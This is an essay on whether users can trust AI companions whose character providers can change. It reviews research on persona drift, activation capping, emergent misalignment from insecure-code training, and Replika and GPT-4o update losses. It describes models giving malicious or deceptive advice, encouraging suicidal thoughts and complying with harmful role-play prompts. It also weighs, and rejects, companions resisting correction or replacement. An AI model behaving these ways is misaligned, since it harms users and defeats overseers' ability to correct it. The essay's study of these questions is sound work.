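Some people change quickly or for the worse. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His doctor reported that Gage became rude and unreliable, and that his friends found him "no longer Gage", although the evidence about his later life is thin. Frontotemporal dementia, a brain disease that often begins in middle age, can make people lose tact and concern for others before anyone suspects illness. People's rankings on personality tests also become less stable in old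 age, and Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, traced this to changes in health.

Drugs can have such effects too. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease cause a minority of patients to gamble or shop compulsively, and the urge often fades when the doctor lowers the dose. A religious convert may sincerely come to believe that wives should keep no secrets from their husbands. Coercion can change what people do without changing their values, as when a friend reveals a secret because someone has threatened her. Mara is concerned with whether her old evidence about a person still applies after one of these changes, which is a separate question from whether they are still the same person.

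Five features of human change usually limit the harm it does. It is slow. It is visible, at least to people who know the person well. It is hard to make, because habits take effort to break and behaving differently may mean losing old friends. People partly direct it themselves and can often explain it. And it is seldom designed by a third party who stands to gain. If Ruth ever develops dementia, its onset will have nothing to do with what Mara told her the week before.

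Friends do influence one another. Mark Alfano argues that calling people generous or hard-working tends to make them so, and that virtue doesn't exist without this social reinforcement. If he is right, Mara's confidence in Ruth has helped make Ruth discreet. But this influence works slowly and in the open, and Ruth can resist it.

Sometimes an interested third party does succeed. After German reunification, the East German dissident Vera Wollenberger learned from secret police files that her husband had been informing on her. She had lived with him for years without detecting it from his everyday conduct.

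### The nightly pill

Suppose that Ruth takes a pill every night and a stranger chooses what is in it. It is usually sugar, but whenever he likes, he can substitute a drug that will make her more talkative by morning, or colder, or eager to please Mara's manager. Ruth will remember everything and feel no different. A week before the wedding, Mara finds out about the pills. She has learned nothing bad about Ruth, who may have only ever taken sugar, but it would be foolish for Mara to rely on her as before.

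The pill removes all five protections at once, so it helps to remove them one at a time, starting with slowness. Ruth wakes up one morning converted to a faith that condemns secrets, and she tells Mara about it at breakfast. She had been looking for such a faith, and she will lose friends over it. Mara can't take back what she has already told Ruth, but she can plead with her and stop confiding in her. Mara's trust until that morning was reasonable, because sudden conversions are rare.

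Ruth's character could also change slowly without Mara noticing, as in the early stages of dementia. Mara would then go on trusting Ruth and might suffer for it. But hidden illness is uncommon, every friendship carries this risk, and nobody would call Mara careless for accepting it.

The difficulty of changing one's character matters less than it first appears to. If Ruth could change her character without effort, though still gradually and in plain view, her scruples would last only as long as she wanted them, but a discreet person has good reason to want them. Mara would be trusting Ruth's decisions about her own character, which friends already do to some extent.

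Suppose a machine fills the pills at random, which removes self-direction, and its effects are as quick, easy to produce and hidden as the stranger's. Of the five protections, only the absence of an interested designer remains. Mara can still reason about this as she would about an illness. If one pill in 10,000 is harmful, Ruth has about a 93% chance of getting through two years unaffected. If one in 1,000 is, her chance drops to 48%. Mara might reasonably keep confiding in Ruth at the first rate and stop at the second.

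When the stranger replaces the machine, these odds no longer apply, because he can choose which night to change the pill. He can give Ruth sugar pills for two years while Mara confides in her more and more, then switch when Mara's secrets are most useful to him. Until then, Mara would see exactly the same behavior from Ruth whether the stranger was kind or patiently scheming. Ruth's promise to keep quiet would be sincere but nearly worthless, since she doesn't control which pill she gets tomorrow.

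Trust can survive a designer with interests of his own if the other protections remain. Suppose Mara's manager spends months courting Ruth with lunches and favours in the hope of gossip. Mara can see this happening, and Ruth can refuse. Similarly, if Ruth's psychiatrist prescribes lithium with her consent, and Ruth can ask about it and stop taking it, Mara has no reason to trust her less just because someone else chose the pill. Trust based on Ruth's character fails when someone with interests of his own can change her before Mara could notice or Ruth could refuse. Mara would then need grounds for trusting him, which her knowledge of Ruth cannot provide.

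Mara's trust in Ruth would turn out well if the stranger never used anything but sugar, and one might argue that Ruth's character would then be as stable as anyone's and the trust well placed. But Mara would only have been lucky, unless she had some reason to think that he would go on choosing sugar.

A harder objection is that strangers already manipulate our conduct for their own purposes. In the situationist experiments, somebody planted the dime, told the students they were late or ordered the volunteer to continue, and participants often failed to show ordinary decency. Outside a laboratory, though, few people can control another person's circumstances so closely, and even in Milgram's standard version 35% of the volunteers stopped before the maximum shock. The volunteers still had their own values to help them resist, but the stranger's pill could remove Ruth's values overnight.

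## Whether an artificial companion has a stable character

Mara's companion seems to have a character. It is patient and a little dry, and most evenings it asks after her mother. An app can have lasting dispositions whether or not it feels anything, so her impression could be right. But a character can be stable in one respect and not in another. A version left unchanged might behave consistently from one evening to the next, but its character might not survive when the provider retrains the model. If the character does last, it could be because of the system itself or because somebody constantly maintains it.

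### One version over many conversations

ANCHOR, a study that Venkit and colleagues published in July 2026, tested whether a companion's character stays consistent over time. It covered 2,008 conversations, 27 personas, four language models and three ways of setting up the companion's memory. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as 44.4% "trajectory accuracy" and near-chance recall of the user's state under every memory set-up. The 44.4% apparently measures how well the companions kept track of how things had developed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. The recall result is clearer, because near chance means that guessing would have worked about as well. Character includes what someone notices, so this is a failure of character as well as memory. A friend who asked after Mara's mother every evening but never noticed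 how Mara was coping would seem polite rather than caring.

The ANCHOR conversations were artificial, but Behnam and colleagues released the records of ten people who had talked with a companion for up to 120 days, 27,218 messages in all. Only 3.4% of these people's messages depended on something outside the current exchange, so Mara's app could keep a very poor record of her past and the flaw would seldom show. The researchers also gave models the same earlier messages under two labels that users never see. When the label was "memories" rather than "earlier messages", the models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it.

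Researchers call a gradual move away from the assigned personality "persona drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. A likely cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes, is that the persona's instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. A description of 500 tokens makes up half the context when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but only about 2% once the conversation reaches 20,000. (A model does not weigh text strictly by length, so this is only a rough picture.)

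This kind of drift tends to make a companion bland. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, 2026) followed seven models through very long dialogues and found that they kept to their personas less and less, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their replies came to resemble those of the same models with no persona. Mara might notice her dry, patient companion starting to sound like a generic assistant.

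More recent evidence suggests greater stability. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated story worlds and answered interview questions along the way. On a 100-point scale for traits, every model with a persona description finished within five points of where it had started, while a model without one lost thirteen. Even so, between 17% and 34% of the performances, depending on the model, failed the study's overall test of whether the character was present. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to 100 personas on eight models. When nothing had happened between two sittings, scores moved by an average of only 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale. After the personas had experienced invented events and reflected on them, scores moved by 0.100 to 0.237. However, the questionnaire measures how personas describe themselves, and Mara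 is worried about how a companion behaves.

Some change is also desirable. In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues complain that developers confuse a consistent identity with emotional rigidity. They distinguish traits that should stay fixed from a psychological state that should respond to events. If Mara's mother died, for example, a companion should not stay as dry as before.

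Situationists ask whether people's traits carry over to unfamiliar settings, and the same question applies to artificial companions. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) placed the same personas in several games with different storylines. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" behaved consistently across games because it could act on that preference by choosing to talk, but a persona described by "high-level thinking" did not, because no particular action corresponds to that trait. Across 30 pairings of model and persona, the number of such concrete habits accounted for about 65% of the variation in how well the persona carried over. If this holds for companions, an instruction never to mention a user's debts unless she does first will protect Mara better than an instruction to be discreet.

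### Measuring character inside the model

A user can judge a companion only by its replies, but its developer can also examine its activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Researchers have found directions in these activations, called "persona vectors", that correspond to particular traits. Roughly, they average the activations for replies that show a trait and subtract the average for replies that don't. The further new activations lie along the resulting vector, the more of the trait the model is likely to show. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers can use these vectors to monitor and control shifts in these traits, both in training and in use.

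In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model's whole persona. They asked three open models, all now fairly old, to play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and collected 1,200 replies for each. They then subtracted the models' average activations during role-play from their average activations in their ordinary, helpful persona, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis shows how close it is to its default persona.

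They then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. One of the things that moved them was emotional disclosure, which Mara does a lot. Leaving the default makes harm more likely, though it is not harmful in itself. The correlation between a model's position after one turn and its rate of harmful answers on the next was 0.39 to 0.52. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging suicidal thoughts.

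The user's latest message predicted the model's position quite well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), and Lu and colleagues concluded that it mattered more than the model's previous position. "Drift" may therefore be the wrong word, since this is more like one of Mischel's if-then patterns. Mara can plan around Ruth's third glass of wine, but she can't very well avoid confiding in a companion.

The models in this experiment had no system prompt and no companion persona, which explains the apparent conflict with Luz de Araujo's finding that personas fade towards the default. A companion moves back towards the generic assistant as its instructions lose influence, while emotional talk may move it away. The lack of a persona in the experiment also limits what Mara's provider could learn from the Assistant Axis. Her companion is already playing a role, so it may be some distance from the default even when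 it is behaving well. Lu and colleagues point out that an angel and a demon are about equally far along the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The provider would do better to track the traits Mara relies on, such as discretion.

Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at selected layers by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

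where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it and τ is a chosen minimum. While the position is at or above τ, nothing changes. When it falls below, the rule adds back just enough of v to return it to τ. In two models this cut harmful answers to role-playing tricks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. It is a real improvement in stability, and the provider controls it entirely, including the choice of v.

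### What retraining does to a character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. No prompt asked for insecure code, and the replies did not mention the flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious or deceptive. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that a user wanted for teaching, did not change in this way. This spread from a narrow task to general conduct is called emergent misalignment.

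One explanation treats it as an inference about character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a language model first learns to imitate countless characters from its reading, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then serves as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

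A malicious person is more likely than a conscientious one to slip a security hole into someone's code, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. In another reported case, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Asking openly for insecure code in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, changes what the examples imply, so the same code no longer makes the model behave badly elsewhere.

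If Mara's provider trained its companion on several thousand conversations in which it steers worried users towards loans, the model would, by this reasoning, learn to be the sort of character who exploits friends. Its advice about her marriage might change too. This reasoning extrapolates from experiments on other subjects. It also implies that a provider that framed the sales training as harmless could perhaps add the new habit and leave the rest of the character intact, which would make Mara much less likely to notice.

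Later work suggests that a shift of this sort is a move to a character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the activations and removed them throughout the harmful training, which cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to a model that had received no such training made it misbehave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the training from its activations beforehand, so a careful provider might get some warning of where an update will go wrong.

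*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears in many families of models, even after very small adjustments to the weights, but that its measured rate varies substantially depending on which judge scores the answers. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. Some of the effect may be a general loss of ability, and researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely.

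A provider may be able to train a stable character into a model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) trained 11 personas into three open models, and these resisted hostile prompts better than personas created by a system prompt or by steering the activations. However, the attackers in those tests could only talk to the model, whereas a provider can retrain it. Ordinary assistant training seems to keep a model in character only weakly. When Lu and colleagues told models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests, the models helped 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% without the role.

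How much of a character survives an update also depends on the method of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains why a model that learns from its own scored replies usually changes less than one that copies outside examples: each step reinforces something it was already fairly likely to write. The loss of old abilities closely follows a quantity called KL divergence,

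KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(reply) × log [p_old(reply) / p_new(reply)],

which is zero if both versions give every reply the same probability and grows as they diverge. A provider could compute this for each update and publish it. But the figure is an average over many prompts. If a new version differed from the old one only when a user mentioned debt, and one prompt in a thousand did so, the average would shrink the difference a thousandfold. Mara has the same difficulty with a friend who is discreet on average.

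### What holds the character in place

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested agents that run over long periods, with and without a persona description in the system-level instructions. The agents had no failures in 20 trials with the description, but failed in some way in 37 of 40 trials without it, for example by beginning to speak as the underlying software. Restoring the description reversed the effect, and the number of earlier exchanges made no clear difference. However, after a conversation with a person that strongly displayed the persona's manner, the agent stayed in character in all 20 trials even without the description. Mara's two years of conversation may therefore help keep her companion's character stable, provided the app keeps including enough of it in the context.

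Developers often assume that the character will need upkeep. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its record of a persona every ten turns, keeping the lasting traits and adding new beliefs and commitments. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a single reminder of about 78 tokens that included a statement of the model's identity. The reminder raised compliance on strict formatting tests by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure and no mention of identity did equally well, so a reminder can improve compliance without strengthening any character.

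A companion might instead maintain its own character. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all running on one model, in a simulated world short of water. Each had a "soul file" that it could not change and a current description of itself that it could. In a short trial, only five of the 25 revised the description when the software prompted them to reflect often, and only one did when it prompted them rarely. Some revisions in a longer pilot sound like a thoughtful person's resolutions, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn that a changed self-description does not show changed values or conduct. The experimenters also decided when the agents would reflect and what they would read when they did.

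People also need outside support to keep a stable character. If Alfano is right, Ruth is discreet partly because her friends treat her as discreet. But that support comes from many people, and none of them can change her character at will. The provider maintains nearly everything that keeps the character of Mara's companion stable, and it can stop doing so or give the companion a different character.

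### Whether a friend's favour has to be robust

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some goods, including friendship, depend on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what actually happens. A friend favours you now and would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different, for example if you were less amusing or if helping you became a nuisance. Someone who is loyal only because disloyalty has never yet benefited them isn't your friend, even though you receive the benefits of friendship for the time being.

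Pettit was writing about people. Applied to a reprogrammable companion, his claim yields an argument against it.

1. A friend's favour must hold across nearby possibilities, including those in which it has become costly.
2. The companion will favour Mara only as long as its provider leaves it disposed to.
3. The provider could easily come to want something else. A lender's offer of commission would be enough.
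4. So there are nearby possibilities in which the companion turns on Mara, though she has done nothing to deserve it.
5. So she does not have a friend's favour now, even if the provider never makes the change.

The last step makes the argument disturbing because it implies that the companion's actual record of kindness, however long, could never be what she takes it to be.

The natural reply is that human friends would fail too if every possibility counted. Ruth is Mara's friend, even though she would stop favouring Mara if a brain injury destroyed her concern for others. Pettit requires favour to come from a disposition, not to survive everything, and a disposition can be real even if something could destroy it. On this view, an update is like a brain injury to the companion, and the fair test is whether the present version would favour Mara when she is rude, dull or about to cancel her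 subscription. It might well pass, since it doesn't get tired of hearing about the same debts, whereas most friends do.

This reply is insufficient because injuries happen whether or not anyone gains from them. A provider that retrains the companion whenever its kindness stops being profitable is more like the stranger who fills Ruth's pills. Mara depends on the companion and the provider together, so it is fairer to test them together, and together they favour her only while doing so is profitable.

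The argument therefore succeeds against companions whose providers are free to change them for gain, but it doesn't show that every reprogrammable companion must fail. How remote the bad possibility is depends on the provider's interests and on what would stop the provider from acting on them. If using confidences for sales would break the law and the provider's contracts, and could not be hidden from users, the possibility is much more remote, even though the software is just as easy to change. Pettit would probably still deny that this is friendship, since the favour would come from restraint imposed on a company and not from attachment to Mara, but the restraint would keep a lender from learning about her debts.

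### Whether a companion should resist change

If changes made by the provider are the danger, one remedy is to build companions that resist them. One reason to want a constant character is that users rely on it. Mara chose what to tell this companion based on how it behaved, and she cannot take any of it back when the behaviour changes. People also suffer when a companion changes, as Lee and colleagues found when they interviewed users. And a firm character would protect against changes caused by people other than the provider. Strangers' posts helped to steer Grok in July 2025, and a companion that reads email will receive text from people who would like to steer it too.

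One argument for keeping artificial companions correctable is that developers make mistakes. If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been able to resist its withdrawal, users would have been stuck with it. Training can also go wrong in ways that developers do not foresee, as the insecure-code experiments show, and a model may have aims that auditors have not yet found. Such faults are harder to repair in a model with a firmer character.

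A companion meant to resist bad changes and accept good ones would have to judge them by its present values, which may be what needs correcting. A flattering model would object to its own replacement as a loss of warmth, and from outside this could look identical to an honest model's objection to an update that would make it flatter people.

The companies that train the leading models have published documents describing the character they want those models to have. The version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude released in January 2026 says that Claude may adapt its tone and play roles, but its underlying values should stay the same, and it should resist attempts to unsettle them through role-play or persistent pressure. However, Claude should accept correction through legitimate human oversight. It may disagree openly and decline to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but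 it should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent Anthropic from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. Anthropic's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a version of Claude could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have, which may be less than Claude has.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026, names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The company retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. For a companion, the most important question is whose intent counts, because Mara intends to keep her debts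 private, while the app's owner may intend to sell loans.

Both documents leave the final say with the developer. That is right for now, because nobody can yet establish a model's values well enough to justify making them permanent. But the documents don't protect Mara if the developer decides to change the model's character, because the developer can rewrite them too. They also describe the character the developer hopes the model will have, which it may not have.

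Mara could still have some grounds for trust if her app runs on another company's model. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses that build on Claude restrict it and give it a persona, but not turn it against users' basic interests. If the app's owner added a standing instruction to recommend loans to anyone who confides a debt, and to present this as a friend's advice, a model with the character Anthropic describes should refuse. Anthropic could still correct the model by retraining it, which it would not resist, but the app's owner could no longer turn it against Mara with a few lines of text.

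A refusal like this matters most when the app's owner does not control the weights. The owner can rewrite its instructions to another company's model, but it cannot retrain the model without that company's permission. If the owner had the weights, the refusal would be a weak barrier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that even a little further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Clever wording might get past the refusal too, given how easily Lu and colleagues talked older models into harmful roles. More simply, the owner can switch overnight to a model that is more likely to comply and give it the same name, dry manner and notes about Mara's mother.

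## When an updated companion is still the same one

Suppose the app's owner makes that model switch one night, and the next day the companion asks Mara how her mother's hospital appointment went. Is this still the companion she has confided in for two years?

Whether an updated companion is still the same one depends on which kind of sameness Mara needs. It has felt sameness if she still recognises it by its name, voice, manner and shared memories. It has evidential sameness if the parts that produced its past conduct are still in place, so that this conduct predicts how it will behave. On Wednesday, Mara's companion has felt sameness but has lost most of its evidential sameness, because the old companion's discretion depended largely on weights that are gone.

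Suppose instead that the model, instructions and filters stay the same, but a fault erases the memory store. The companion greets Mara politely and asks whether she has any family. She may well feel that her friend has died. Yet if she told it about the debts again, it would probably treat them much as it did before.

After the fault, the companion would not behave exactly as before, since old conversations help keep it in character, and it won't ask about Mara's mother if it has forgotten her. Whether it is still the same companion, as far as Mara's evidence is concerned, depends on which behavior is in question. The fault leaves her evidence about its discretion mostly intact but ruins her evidence about its attentiveness.

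### What makes someone seem the same

When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give some traits much more weight than others. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) reports that five experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in 2014 found that memories of one's life and emotions mattered a good deal, but that traits with social significance mattered especially. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) summarises this line of work as showing that a change in someone's morality or personality disrupts their identity more than a change in memories or desires. It adds that Strohminger and Nichols's work shows the same pattern in how people see loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. Phineas Gage's friends also complained about his conduct.

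This habit makes sense with people, because the traits that make Ruth seem like Ruth include the ones Mara trusts her for. If Ruth lost her scruples, she would soon stop seeming like herself. And no one can put Ruth's memories and sense of humour into another person. With an artificial companion, Mara can seldom observe the moral traits until something tests them, and the traits she does observe are easy to copy.

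Ru has proposed a theory of how users of long-lived robots might judge whether a robot is still the same one. A user forms a mental picture of the particular robot from three kinds of information: how to recognise it (its voice or way of moving), what it is usually like (its humour, goals and habits) and what it is to her (their history and routines). After an update, she compares the robot with this picture. Some cues count for more than others, and a strong match on one can make up for a poor match on another. She may judge the robot to be the same, someone else or anything in between. Knowing why the change happened, or having had a say in it, can also affect her judgement.

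Nobody has tested the theory as a whole. Ru calls its mechanisms testable conjectures, draws much of the support for them from research on people, and warns that the human ranking of traits may not apply to AI. Ru also cites a short 2013 experiment on agents that moved from one body to another. An agent's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but memory alone did not convince them that it was the same agent.

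Ru wants designers to find out which information users rely on most to recognise an agent, and to protect that information through updates. This could spare people distress. A provider would also learn which features to keep while changing everything else.

### When Replika turned cold

The best-studied case of users feeling such a loss is Replika, a companion app. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users, who rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend. Only close family scored higher. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47.

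On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere without telling them. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

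De Freitas and colleagues examined 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60, though many of the apparently joyful posts were ironic or nostalgic. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users blamed changes in the companion, and in 40 they described losing it. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

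How much the companions had really changed is unclear. If Luka altered only what they would say about sex, most of what produced their ordinary behavior remained, and a user's earlier evidence about their patience, for example, was still good. But some users without subscriptions, who had never had erotic role-play, also said their companions' personalities had changed.

Reddit posts cannot show what causes a feeling of loss, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when the companion turned cold but otherwise thought and acted as before, and 8 when nothing changed. An option to return to the old version lowered the 51 to 39. When the companion had not changed, though, the same option raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. A companion can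 evidently feel less like the same one even when nothing about it has changed.

In the last experiment, with 302 users, an imagined improvement with no loss of warmth was enough to make a companion seem less like itself. Users scored loss of original identity at 46 for a companion that had only become better at understanding feelings and staying on topic, compared with 18 for an unchanged companion. A companion that could now be in love with over 600 other users at once scored 57. People may react differently to real updates.

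### The loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though it later brought the older model back for a time. Unlike Luka, OpenAI had announced the new model in advance. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes De Freitas's comparison of the two episodes, which used 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both described the chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". OpenAI's advance notice may have softened the reaction, but Replika's users were also more likely to want intimacy from their chatbot, and a comparison of two events cannot separate these explanations.

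Unlike some of Replika's users, people who felt they had lost GPT-4o were right that the old model had gone. But not everyone felt a loss. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a forum for people with AI partners, about a sixth of which concerned updates and loss. After the same change of model, one user wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", while another, who had kept logs, custom instructions and a small daily ritual, wrote that "we never lost each other". Lee and colleagues found users doing similar things to preserve a relationship, including moving the companion to another company's platform.

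Some people don't accept that a companion can move to a different model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* quotes one user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For predicting how Rui will behave, this view is closer to the truth than the view that he can move. Logs and instructions can restore a manner of speaking, but not the weights that helped determine whether he would encourage a rash decision.

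The study that The Decoder describes also suggests, from a small sample, that the grief was more than anger at having no choice. Demands for rights were more common in posts that presented the switch as forced, but language of grief and attachment appeared in 13% to 17% of posts however strongly the writer complained of coercion.

Many users in the partners' forum also complained that a companion's personality had drifted while the model supposedly stayed the same. Some of them may have noticed an unannounced change to the model. One user reported that GPT-5 had denied that it was the same being as before, though a companion's statements about this aren't evidence either way.

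### Thirty disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far, covering 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a provider withdrew an app, a character or a model. The others included new models, tighter filters and limits on how much people could chat. Nineteen events had enough Reddit discussion to analyse, about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after.

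Software classified each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and separately scored the language of grief. For each of the five signs, Do and colleagues then fitted a model that in simplified form is

log-odds of the sign on day t = baseline + b × t + controls + D × (θ + ψ × t).

Here t counts days from the change, b is the existing trend, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. θ is the sudden jump, and ψ is any later change in the trend. The controls are the same measurements on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which should reflect anything that was affecting people generally.

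For an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts just includes no change. These shifts are small. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

The type of event made more difference. The term "relational discontinuity", from Do and colleagues, covers changes that remove or heavily restrict something a relationship depended on, such as access to the model or permission for romantic talk. After these events, the jump in the odds was 1.46 times as large for suicidal expression and 1.35 times as large for loneliness. Oddly, the language of grief also became more positive in tone. When providers offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, the jump in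 loneliness was 1.49 times as large. Some of the distress faded within the two weeks.

The figures describe what keen users wrote in public, not their mental health. Nineteen events are few for comparing four risk factors, and several intervals for the differences between events include zero. Other news on the same day could also explain part of a jump.

For Mara, how the researchers chose events matters more. They listed an event only if users had visibly complained or had lost access altogether. This excluded changes that nobody noticed, so the study can measure the harm of feeling that a companion is lost, but not the harm of continuing to trust one that has changed.

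The classification has a similar limit. Do and colleagues rated the withdrawal of GPT-4o as high in relational discontinuity and the flattering update of April 2025 as low, because people could still use GPT-4o and its features after the update. That makes sense for predicting grief, but for someone deciding whether to take a companion's advice about her marriage, the flattering update may have been worse because it changed the advice and little else.

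The table sorts some of these events by both kinds of sameness. The last column is a rough judgement based on which part of the system changed.

| Event | Felt sameness | Evidential sameness |
|---|---|---|
| SpicyChat's companions leave Apple's app store but stay on the web | Kept | Kept |
| Chai shows some users only the last 14 days of chat | Weaker for people who reread old conversations | Probably kept for most conduct |
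| Replika removes erotic role-play | Lost for many | Lost for intimacy, unclear for the rest |
| GPT-4o becomes flattering | Largely kept at first | Lost for honest advice |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Lost for many, kept by some who carried notes across | Mostly lost |

The closure of the companion app Soulmate is an extreme case. Do and colleagues cite a study by Banks, who questioned 58 of its users around that time. Many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A rebuilt companion may feel familiar, but the old one's conduct is hardly any evidence of how the new one will behave, because even the provider is different.

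### Whether trust needs a lasting self

Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, argues that trust requires a self that persists over time. If so, Mara cannot trust a series of versions unless one self persists through them. On this account, trusting someone means holding them responsible for doing what one expects of them, so they must last long enough to be responsible. Buechner also argues that people must trust themselves before they can trust others, and that self-trust lasting only five minutes makes no sense.

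The argument is aimed at reductionists about the self, above all Derek Parfit, who denied that any such further thing exists. As Buechner explains Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as Ruth's memory today of what she did yesterday. It comes in degrees, and it can hold between each day and the next without holding across all of them. Ruth may remember yesterday, and may have remembered the day before when yesterday came, but no longer remember that earlier day now. Continuity consists of a chain of overlapping links, so it holds between the first day and the last even if no direct link does.

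Buechner thinks Parfit's view destroys trust. If a person's future self may be so weakly connected to her that it amounts to someone else, she can't vouch for what it will do. Artificial agents raise a further problem when they break down and are repaired. If Parfit is right, whether the repaired agent is the same one may be a matter of convention, and people can't justify expecting things of an agent if they have merely decided that it is the same one.

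One can reply that Mara's expectations need not depend on the convention. She may be free to decide whether to call Wednesday's companion the same one, but which weights are running and whether the new model will steer her towards a lender are matters of fact. It also wouldn't help her much if the companion had a lasting self. Ruth presumably keeps whatever self she has while a stranger fills her pills, but Mara would still be foolish to rely on her.

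On a view like Parfit's, trust can come in degrees, as connectedness does. Mara's evidence about Ruth from last year counts for more than her evidence from their schooldays, and she doesn't have to say when the schoolgirl ceased to exist. The danger with a companion is that each of twenty small updates may leave it very like the version before, yet the last version may have little in common with the one Mara first confided in. No single update would have been the one she should have noticed.

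Parfit's best-known example is a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. He held that "she survived" and "she died and a replica took her place" are two descriptions of the same facts. The overnight switch of Mara's companion preserves much less than this machine would, because the new model receives the notes and the persona description but not the old model's dispositions.

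Buechner's argument is stronger for promises. If the old version told Mara that her secret was safe, it is hard to say whether the new one is bound by that. According to Buechner, Parfit found no argument that settled whether people can deserve punishment for past crimes if his view of the self is right. Buechner suspects that an artificial agent could take part in trust without having a lasting self, provided it had the concept of one and could reason with it. But Mara's old and new models could both meet that condition, so it would not settle who must keep the promise. In practice, the responsibility falls on the provider, which still exists after an update and can be sued.

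### Two mistakes Mara could make

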